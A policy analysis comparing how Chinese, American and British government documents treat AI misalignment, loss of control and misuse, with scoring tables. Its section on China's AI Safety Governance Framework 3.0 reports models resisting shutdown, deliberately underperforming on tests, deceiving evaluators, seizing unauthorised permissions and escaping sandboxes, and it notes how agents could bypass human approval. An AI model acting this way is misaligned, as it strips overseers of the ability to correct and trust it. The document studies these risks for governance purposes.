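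The reports show that Chinese academics can publish on superintelligence escaping control and present the work at prominent events. The first came out at the Shanghai Forum and the second at the World AI Conference. CGAIG, the Fudan centre behind the second report, released a companion volume with it, based on Tencent Research Institute's principle of reassuring the public and empowering humanity. Under this principle, people should at least be able to understand an AI system, intervene in it and trace what it did. Tencent Research Institute also contributed to the 2049 report, an optimistic forecast whose published summaries contain no such conditions.

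### American and British outlooks

The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-term analysis for the American government, published *Global Trends 2040* in March 2021. A short passage on existential risks lists "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The council considered such events unlikely and hard to forecast, and recommended preparing for them in general terms. It did not explain how AI might get out of control or suggest a safeguard. The report gave more attention to misuse, including government surveillance and synthetic media that could destabilise societies.

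That document was published more than a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it was closing the unit that produced the series, and said the draft of the next edition had not met professional standards.

The British Government Office for Science went further in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, which it published in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Its five scenarios for 2030 range from disappointing progress to a system so capable that nobody can test it for every use. In one scenario, developers release powerful but unpredictable open models, and both misuse and accidents cause serious harm.

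The office concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from advanced AI, but noted that many experts thought one very unlikely. It said that to pose such a threat, an AI system would have to gain some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and be able to manipulate them while defeating countermeasures. The AI might do this because it was misaligned and sought power, or as a side effect of something else. This account reaches step 2.

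The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is a more recent Western example. According to Yang and colleagues, it ranks AI among the risks that grow most sharply over time. The concerns it describes include economic growth without jobs, mass disinformation and the gradual transfer of important decisions from people to algorithms. That transfer resembles passive loss of control.

The British and World Economic Forum documents were written to identify risks, while the Chinese academies were choosing research problems and promising technologies, so the British and Forum documents would probably give more space to catastrophe regardless of nationality. *Global Trends 2040* is a better test of national differences because it is a general outlook. It says little about runaway AI, but still more than the summaries of the 2049 report do. A small national difference may therefore remain,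 though a single American passage is weak evidence for it.

The scores below use the five-step scale, and those for *ASI: Minority Report* are based on its summary. CAST's 2025 score for misuse takes Wang's explanation into account. The Fudan reports score higher than the British one because they propose measures, even though the British report explains more clearly how control might fail.

| Outlook | Misalignment | Loss of control | Misuse | Catastrophic or existential risk |
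|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, 20 problems (2026) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| CAST list (2025) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CAST list (2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fudan, *ASI: Minority Report* (2025) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fudan, *Risk Transformation* (2026) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| US, *Global Trends 2040* (2021) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| UK, *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

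## What do China's national development plans say about AI risk?

China's national development plans call for safe AI but do not explain how people might lose control of it. The 2017 AI plan comes closest when it mentions "robot alienation", a term it does not define. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contain more detailed arrangements for monitoring AI, but the few dangers they mention are more ordinary than loss of control.

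These plans affect what the government does more than the outlooks do. Five-year plans in particular influence budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter article on the latest plan. Regulators can still act on a risk that a plan omits, but other officials have less reason to spend money on it.

### The 2017 plan

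For each of three dates, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set goals for rules as well as for technology and industry.

| Date | Technology | Core AI industry | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major theoretical breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
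| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

The State Council wanted to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The dangers it listed just before this phrase were changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy and challenges to international relations. "Controllable" therefore seems to mean that the government can manage AI's effects on society, and nothing in the passage suggests concern about AI resisting its operators.

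The plan also proposed an early-warning mechanism for AI security, tests for algorithms and products, and supervision from design to use. Evaluators were to assess a system's complexity, uncertainty and interpretability (how well people can understand how it works). Such tests might reveal a dangerous system, but the State Council's stated priorities for supervision were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

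"Robot alienation" appears once, beside "safety supervision", in a list of problems for countries to study together. In Marxist philosophy, alienation happens when something people have made comes to have power over them. In that sense, robot alienation would mean machines turning against their makers, which is close to both misalignment and loss of control. It could also mean that robots estrange people from their work or from one another. The first reading fits better with a call for safety supervision, but the State Council did not define the term.

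Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council asked researchers to combine human and machine intelligence so that learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It did not link this goal to robot alienation.

### Changing priorities after 2017

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) divide Chinese policy since 2017 into four periods. The first began with the AI plan and lasted until early 2020. It combined heavy investment with little regulation, and the science ministry led the work. From 2020 to late 2022, the leadership tightened its control of technology companies, and the CAC, the internet regulator, became the dominant agency.

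ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind while the economy was weak. Regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, gained influence. The fourth period began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model competitive with the best American ones. Singer and Sheehan thought the leadership might tighten control again, but that a weak economy could discourage this.

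By 2025, China had some of the control capabilities that the State Council had promised. Companies had to register their algorithms, and 238 generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. But the CAC's audits focused on how models answered politically sensitive questions, which offers little protection against a system that acts against its operators' wishes.

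Singer and Sheehan also found that, after ChatGPT's release, senior academics and experts with close government ties began to warn of catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. They judged progress to be slow and mostly confined to these experts.

### AI Plus

In a July 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan described AI Plus as a "policy meme", a rallying cry with no division of duties among ministries. A month later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set numerical targets for it and put the NDRC in charge of coordination.

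The State Council wants the adoption rate of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not say how officials should measure adoption. Press reports sometimes misstate the 2030 target as 90% of the economy, which is a much larger claim.

The last of the document's 14 numbered points covers security capabilities. The State Council names three sources of risk: models whose workings people cannot see, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It calls for assessment in advance, continuous monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

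This passage is more specific about technical faults than the 2017 plan, but none of the three faults amounts to loss of control. Opaque models make misalignment harder to detect, because developers cannot easily check what a system is pursuing, but the State Council does not make this connection. It also sets no conditions on what the agents may do without a person's approval. The passage on global governance repeats the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", again applying it to the development of AI in general.

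### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's national legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* also gives 52 for the draft of the new plan, but 11 for the previous plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* counts 30 in the new plan. The counting methods probably differ, but mentions of AI clearly increased.

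Most of the plan's AI content is about adoption. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, calls for AI to help breed crops, forecast energy output, tutor students, assist doctors and keep people company. Robots are to do jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. The plan also calls for robots to train and evolve across virtual and physical settings, an idea close to the 2049 report's argument that AI needs a body. It does not mention checking how this changes the robots' behaviour.

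The plan's main safety passage, in the second section of Chapter 14, calls for a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" covering "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". Regulators are to strengthen algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment, and to explore how to divide liability among developers, operators and users. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* traces the wording on monitoring and emergencies to remarks by Xi Jinping at a Politburo study session in April 2025. It also notes that the plan's only concrete examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

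The planners included a more ambitious goal, "exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or AI with many purposes, so the goal may not be to match human intelligence. The research priorities include interpretability, which could help developers find unwanted goals in a model, but the planners list it among key algorithms for progress in AI, not as a safeguard.

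*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* argues that it is sensible not to name specific risks in a document that must stay relevant for five years. This is only partly convincing, because the planners are specific elsewhere. They name gallium oxide as a chip material and call for 500,000 new base stations for advanced 5G. They also include a programme to defend the Earth against asteroids, so they were willing to plan for an unlikely catastrophe.

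AI safety is also missing from the plan's 20 headline indicators. Eight of these are binding targets, including forest coverage, grain production capacity and average years of schooling. AI adoption has no headline indicator either, although the digital economy's share of output does.

China's planners want to explore "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries, which include robots and other AI with a physical body. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina forum that under this approach, regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks appear. China has taken a similar approach to generative AI. This can work for deepfakes, because regulators can see the first cases and respond, but it is much less suitable for loss of control, where the first serious case might be impossible to reverse.

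### The reports issued with the plan

Some documents accompanying the plan went slightly further. Premier Li Qiang's government work report, which sets the priorities for 2026, called for "improving AI governance". According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, no earlier work report had included language on governing AI. The phrase is very general, and the work report also urged faster adoption of AI agents.

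The NDRC's report was more specific, calling for faster work on an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier, the NDRC had written only of integrating safety and ethics into AI research and use. The new wording gives officials a framework to build, and it comes from the agency that coordinates AI Plus. But it does not specify which risks the framework should cover, so the framework could address severe dangers or only fraud and faulty products.

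The clearest statement about control came at a press conference, where Li Lecheng, the Minister of Industry and Information Technology, said that AI must "remain under the control of people". Unlike "controllable development", this refers to human control over AI itself, which is enough for step 1 on loss of control. However, the remark is not part of the plan.

Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a member of the national political advisory body, went further, warning that AI with superhuman abilities and extensive permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed that several departments set up a joint system for AI security emergencies and hold regular drills, which would add practical detail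 to the plan's brief reference to emergency response.

### A subdued plan or an all-in bet?

Observers disagree about how enthusiastic the planners are. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, calls the central government's tone "remarkably subdued" given the success of Chinese models. According to a summary published with the article, the tone reflects worries about employment, and state money favours industrial automation over the most advanced research.

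In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati describes an "all-in embrace" of AI. She wrote before the legislature adopted the plan and relied partly on AI Plus, whose targets she regards as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She thinks the leadership expects AI to help with problems as different as an ageing population, crime and climate change. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, working from the adopted plan, similarly sees AI as the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation.

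The two views are compatible because the planners are fully committed to using AI throughout the economy but restrained about AGI. The plan gives AGI one short phrase, and Johanna Costigan observes in the DigiChina forum that the work report does not mention it. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) connects the pledge of "extraordinary measures" with AI, but in the translated plan the pledge applies to chips, machine tools, basic software and several other technologies, not to AI models.

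Chen explains the restraint in terms of jobs, and Costigan explains it as giving priority to AI that is useful now. A government that doubted AGI would arrive soon could also write the same phrase, so the restraint is not evidence of concern about losing control.

### What changed between 2017 and 2026

The arrangements for managing risk became more concrete. In 2017 the State Council promised laws and assessments that did not yet exist. By 2026, planners could strengthen registration and assessment systems already in operation. The 2017 plan also mentioned solutions for emergencies in complex situations, while the newer documents make emergency response a standard part of AI risk management.

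The planners were concerned about employment throughout, and they kept proposing safeguards without describing a severe failure that the safeguards should prevent. They dropped the term "robot alienation" even as they began to mention general AI, so the plans' language came no closer to misalignment as the technology advanced.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework did mention loss of control, and Xi mentioned it in his speech four months after the legislature adopted the plan.

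The scores below use the five-step scale. The 2017 plan's scores for misalignment and loss of control depend on reading "robot alienation" as machines turning against people. On the other reading, both scores would be 0.

| Plan | Misalignment | Loss of control | Misuse | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| AI Plus (2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
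| 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The scores of 3 for misuse reflect promises to punish data abuse and, in 2026, deepfakes. Neither plan mentions terrorists or criminals using AI to develop weapons. AI Plus scores 0 because the risks it names are faults in AI systems, not harm that people cause deliberately.

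## Which Chinese government documents discuss loss of control and misuse?

China's fullest official account of loss of control and misuse is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has published a version every September since 2024. The first version describes loss of control as a future possibility. The third, from September 2026, describes models that have already disabled their own shutdown scripts. Chinese leaders and diplomats also call for keeping AI under human control, and a policy from May 2026 applies this idea to AI agents. None of these texts is known to name a capability at which a developer would have to stop.

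### Version 1.0: a risk for the future

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in algorithms, data and systems, and application risks, which come from how people use AI. It lists loss of control as an ethical risk within the application group. TC260 could not rule out that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself and seek power. In 2017, the State Council had only mentioned "robot alienation", without defining it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, highlights the framework's substantial treatment of frontier risks.

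The passage lists what such an AI might do but doesn't explain why. One common explanation is that extra resources help with almost any goal, so a system could seek them without wanting power for its own sake. Without an explanation like this, a developer has little idea what to test for. The closest countermeasure is efficient emergency controls for AI in key sectors, which could apply to any kind of fault.

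TC260 was more practical about misuse. It warned that AI could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it recommended tracing what people use AI systems for. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes the framework as non-binding guidance for developers, service providers and users.

Drafters added a mention of chemical and biological weapons to a Chinese technical standard in 2024 and removed it from a later draft, according to Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American documents on AI. Regulators may have remained concerned about these weapons, since the framework still covers them. But the deletion matters in practice, because companies would have to test for a risk listed in the standard, whereas they need not act on a warning in the framework.

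### Version 2.0: weapons knowledge and open models

In September 2025 TC260 added a third group of risks, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society. It also added the possibility of a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence, which would leave little time for the "trigger-based regulation" that China's planners want to explore.

TC260 discussed weapons in more detail than before. Sheehan and Singer consider the new passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. TC260 feared that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It therefore proposed excluding sensitive data on missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training.

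This countermeasure addresses only part of the danger. A model trained without the data would contain less information about weapons, but it could still find a document and explain it to the user. To prevent that, a developer would also have to restrict what the model can look up or make it refuse certain requests.

The section on open-source models has a similar gap. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models whose parameters anyone can download. TC260 said that a defect in a popular base model can spread to every product that companies build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models." It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessment addresses the first risk but does nothing to stop criminals from retraining a sound model.

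TC260 adopted a principle of preventing loss of control and put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, under which people should have a control system at critical stages and make the final decision. This version also includes the "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an expert explainer of the framework, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important changes and thought it brought existential risks into policy considerations.

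Version 2.0 is not binding either. It grades risks by a system's level of intelligence and by the nature and scale of its use. Ten days after publication, however, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though TC260 also issued it in English. TC260 released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, and a week later Chinese diplomats presented a different AI initiative at the United Nations. If they are right, the framework's warnings about loss of control are better evidence of official thinking than they would be in a text written for foreign readers. But those warnings are only part of a list of nearly thirty risks, and control of political content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

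### Version 3.0: models that resist and deceive

TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the work and that the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre took part, along with research institutes and companies.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three groups of risks but changes the first. Alongside hallucinations and vulnerability to attack, it now includes models that behave differently from what people expect. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions.

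A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems outside it.

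TC260 may have had a recent case in mind for the last of these. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September Reuters report carried by The Standard.

Version 1.0 treated AI escaping human control as an ethical question about the future. TC260 now treats deception and resistance to shutdown as model defects, which engineers can already look for. It also suggests that these defects arise because training does not align a model well enough for it to absorb safety rules. None of the national development plans contains such an explanation of misalignment.

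In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models and algorithms learn to optimise themselves and each improvement helps to produce the next. Its longer-term worry is that people might not be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of this process. Published summaries of the 2049 report present AI's ability to improve itself only as a milestone.

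TC260 discusses cyberattacks in more detail than any other kind of misuse. Attackers can now give instructions in ordinary language, and may build autonomous weapons that spread. TC260 also describes attacks that no person intended. An agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself that it needs to break into another system, for example to fetch a file it has no permission to read. The user has not misused the agent, and the operator may still be able to switch it off, so the case falls between misuse and loss of control.

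TC260's chapter on robots also describes how one machine's failure could spread through a connected group, for example in warehouses, traffic systems and production lines. Such chains of failure would become more likely if robots became as common as smartphones, as forecast, but the summaries of the 2049 report do not mention this risk.

TC260 is more critical of both open and closed models than it was in 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check a closed model's safety mechanisms. Anyone can remove the safety mechanisms from an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy.

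### Can the proposed safeguards work?

Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the appendix to a company's personnel rules. An agent receives its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. To retire an agent, the operator withdraws its credentials and removes any processes still running.

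These rules would limit the damage from an agent that makes mistakes. They are less reliable against the behaviour in TC260's examples, because an agent that takes unauthorised permissions can bypass human approval of its actions. An operator would therefore need an independent monitor that the agent could not alter.

In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on the website of the national radio broadcaster CNR, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies will assess themselves, third parties will verify the results and regulators will make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same article that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still lacking. More frequent tests would help, but TC260 reports that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

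The scores below use the five-step scale. They rise mainly for misalignment, because TC260 had already proposed measures against weapons misuse in 2024.

| Framework | Misalignment | Loss of control | Misuse | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 (2024) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 (2025) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Version 3.0 (2026) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The scores do not show how TC260 ranks these dangers against its other goals. In version 3.0, it calls innovation the first priority and wants regulatory sandboxes in which companies can try new products and correct their mistakes. It classes foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It also calls for prompt action against risks to human survival and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk.

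### Rules for AI agents

Some of these ideas are moving from guidance towards rules. In May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk for AI agents. According to The Standard, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

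The word "operational" narrows the meaning considerably. The policy assumes that someone will notice the agent's behaviour and correct it, so it would probably cover the case of the coding tool that wiped a database, which the International AI Safety Report's definition excludes. The narrower aim is still useful, because a company that can stop an agent during a small incident is better prepared for a large one.

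The policy scores 3 for loss of control. The Standard calls its provisions requirements, but a company told to "improve" an ability cannot know when it has done enough, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had not. A mandatory national standard for agent safety, now being drafted, could set clearer requirements, such as how quickly an operator must be able to stop an agent or which actions need a person's approval. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first standard of its kind in the world.

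The drafters can draw on a recent warning from Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, the CAC. On 1 September 2026 Wang urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real production systems. The Standard reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had got around a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute the month before.

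Earlier documents on emergencies were less specific. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines TC260 issued in September 2025 for classifying and responding to AI security incidents did not explicitly address frontier risks. The newsletter also covers a legal revision that mentions AI but places no new binding duties on AI developers. China has usually added AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a general AI law, so the agent standard may become binding before there is any statute on loss of control.

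### What Chinese leaders tell the world

Chinese diplomats were talking about keeping AI under control before the first framework appeared. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people had to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and similar statements. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to cooperate against the dangers of superintelligence, and it chose quotations that show China's willingness to do so.

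Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 made human control of AI a principle of Chinese diplomacy, though it does not describe how people might lose that control. In it, China asked countries to work together against terrorists and organised criminals who misuse AI. China also supported discussions within the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, and proposed using AI to prevent AI risks.

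In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, one of the few commitments in the diplomatic record that rules out a specific use of AI. Two months later Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, renewed the call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, Premier Li Qiang argued at the conference that people should always control AI. Li said that countries should agree on a global framework as soon as possible, but did not specify what it should contain.

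Xi was more direct when he opened the following year's conference on 17 July 2026. He said that because AI was advancing at "staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The speech would reach step 3 on the five-step scale for both loss of control and misuse, although Xi did not describe a mechanism.

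Two months later, TC260 put Xi's sentence almost unchanged into version 3.0's fifth principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", and added a reference to agents whose behaviour gets out of control. The principle therefore has the leadership's explicit support, and officials drafting the agent standard can cite it.

After several American researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to version 3.0 of the framework and spoke of stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. Chinese state media were meanwhile attacking American proposals for a slowdown.

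Talks with the United States have produced less detail. After meeting Xi in November 2026, President Donald Trump said the two countries had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

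### What "control" means in these texts

Xi's speech is harder to interpret because *shikong*, "loss of control", is ambiguous. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it can mean either that a person or machine stops following rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to direct and manage that person or machine. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is out of control in the first sense, even if its operator can switch it off immediately.

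The May policy on agents mostly concerns the first sense. Xi's demand that AI should always remain under human control suggests the second, but he did not say whether he meant a machine that resists people or people who stop supervising it. It is therefore reasonable for Rebecca Arcesati to doubt that the speech shows a concern with misalignment. Version 3.0 supports a less sceptical reading, because TC260 attached Xi's words to a document that discusses deceptive models and self-improvement at length.

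The political and technical meanings of control also overlap. Sheehan and Singer describe the fear behind version 2.0 as AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". Chinese leaders can therefore take the danger seriously for their own reasons, without accepting American researchers' accounts of how it would arise.

A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 thought that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not decided what they thought of it. The documents are consistent with this view. TC260 describes resistance to shutdown in detail, but Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, stressed other dangers in an essay that September. According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Chen put deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability first and cyber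 threats second, and did not mention extinction. A security minister would be likely to stress those dangers anyway, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's views than of the whole leadership's.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. But research on keeping control of advanced AI could take many years, so a government might need to start well before the danger became likely.

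### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Some of China's most explicit warnings come from the scientists who represent it in international AI safety discussions. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that they presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

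MIRI names three of the association's leaders: Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who warned about harmful DNA at the Tengchong forum; Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University; and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but sees substantial obstacles at home and growing tensions abroad.

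All three leaders have spoken of deadly dangers from superhuman AI. Yao said in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Zeng signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. He told a panel in April 2026 that scientists had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) prints excerpts from his interview with a commentator at the Party newspaper People's Daily, in which he explains why safety should come first. China Daily adds that the views are not necessarily its own.

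These statements are not government policy, and the association may be losing influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that a new international body, which China was then setting up, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main channel for AI safety governance. Version 3.0 of the framework names the World AI Cooperation Organization, but not the association, in its principle on international cooperation. An intergovernmental body could negotiate agreements that scientists cannot, but its members would probably be less free to discuss extinction.

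### What is still thin

China's official documents set few fixed limits on AI capabilities. Version 3.0 has five risk levels, according to OhmyNews, and TC260 bases them on a system's setting, its intelligence and how widely people use it. Levels set this way can call for more care in a hospital than at a games company. A capability threshold instead specifies a test result, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and what the developer must do if a system reaches it. Published accounts of the Chinese levels mention no such threshold.

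Conditions for a pause are missing too. Circuit breakers would let an operator stop a running system, but they would not stop a company from training a more capable one. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies either. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Most of these could support a pause if regulators decided what result would require one.

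TC260 has dealt with the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons since 2024. China's later white paper on arms control mentions only the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses and, as Concordia AI notes, does not address AI's role in biological, nuclear or cyber misuse. TC260's non-binding framework therefore remains the main official statement on those subjects. Arms control diplomats may have left them out because they were waiting for negotiations.

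Officials also avoid the word "existential". TC260 writes of "catastrophic risks" and dangers to human survival, while academics such as Hong and Yao use the stronger term. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might form goals that conflict with human expectations and endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest statement about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

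## How have American government documents treated these risks?

American government documents have treated AI risk differently under each recent president. Barack Obama's officials discussed superintelligence and concluded that it should have little effect on policy. Joe Biden ordered developers to report whether their models could help people make weapons or could evade human control. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his AI strategy covers weapons and cyberattacks but not misalignment. The emphasis shifted again in 2026. Members of Congress have since proposed stricter rules than any White House document contains, but none of their bills is law.

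### From Obama to Biden

In October 2016 a committee of Obama's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee described how an AI system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were beyond human understanding or control. It acknowledged that in the worst case humanity could become extinct, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

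The committee thought general AI was at least decades away. Its main argument, which did not depend on this timing, was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and pay for research on longer-term ones. This argument is persuasive for research into reliable systems, which is useful either way, but less so for limits on AI that improves itself, because a government would have little reason to impose them unless it took the danger seriously.

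The committee treated misalignment as a practical engineering problem. It borrowed researchers' example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish faster. It asked AI and safety specialists to build a mature field of AI safety engineering.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its final report, in March 2021, was mostly about competing with China and defending against hostile uses of AI. The commissioners warned of faster cyberattacks and of pathogens engineered with AI's help. They also feared that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by accident, and wanted the United States, Russia and China to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They gave much more space to the reliability of military AI than to superintelligence. *Global Trends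 2040*, published the same month, however, listed "runaway AI" among existential risks.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies training a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under an interim threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a small specialised model could still help someone design a pathogen.

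The order defined these models by the harm they could do, and gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
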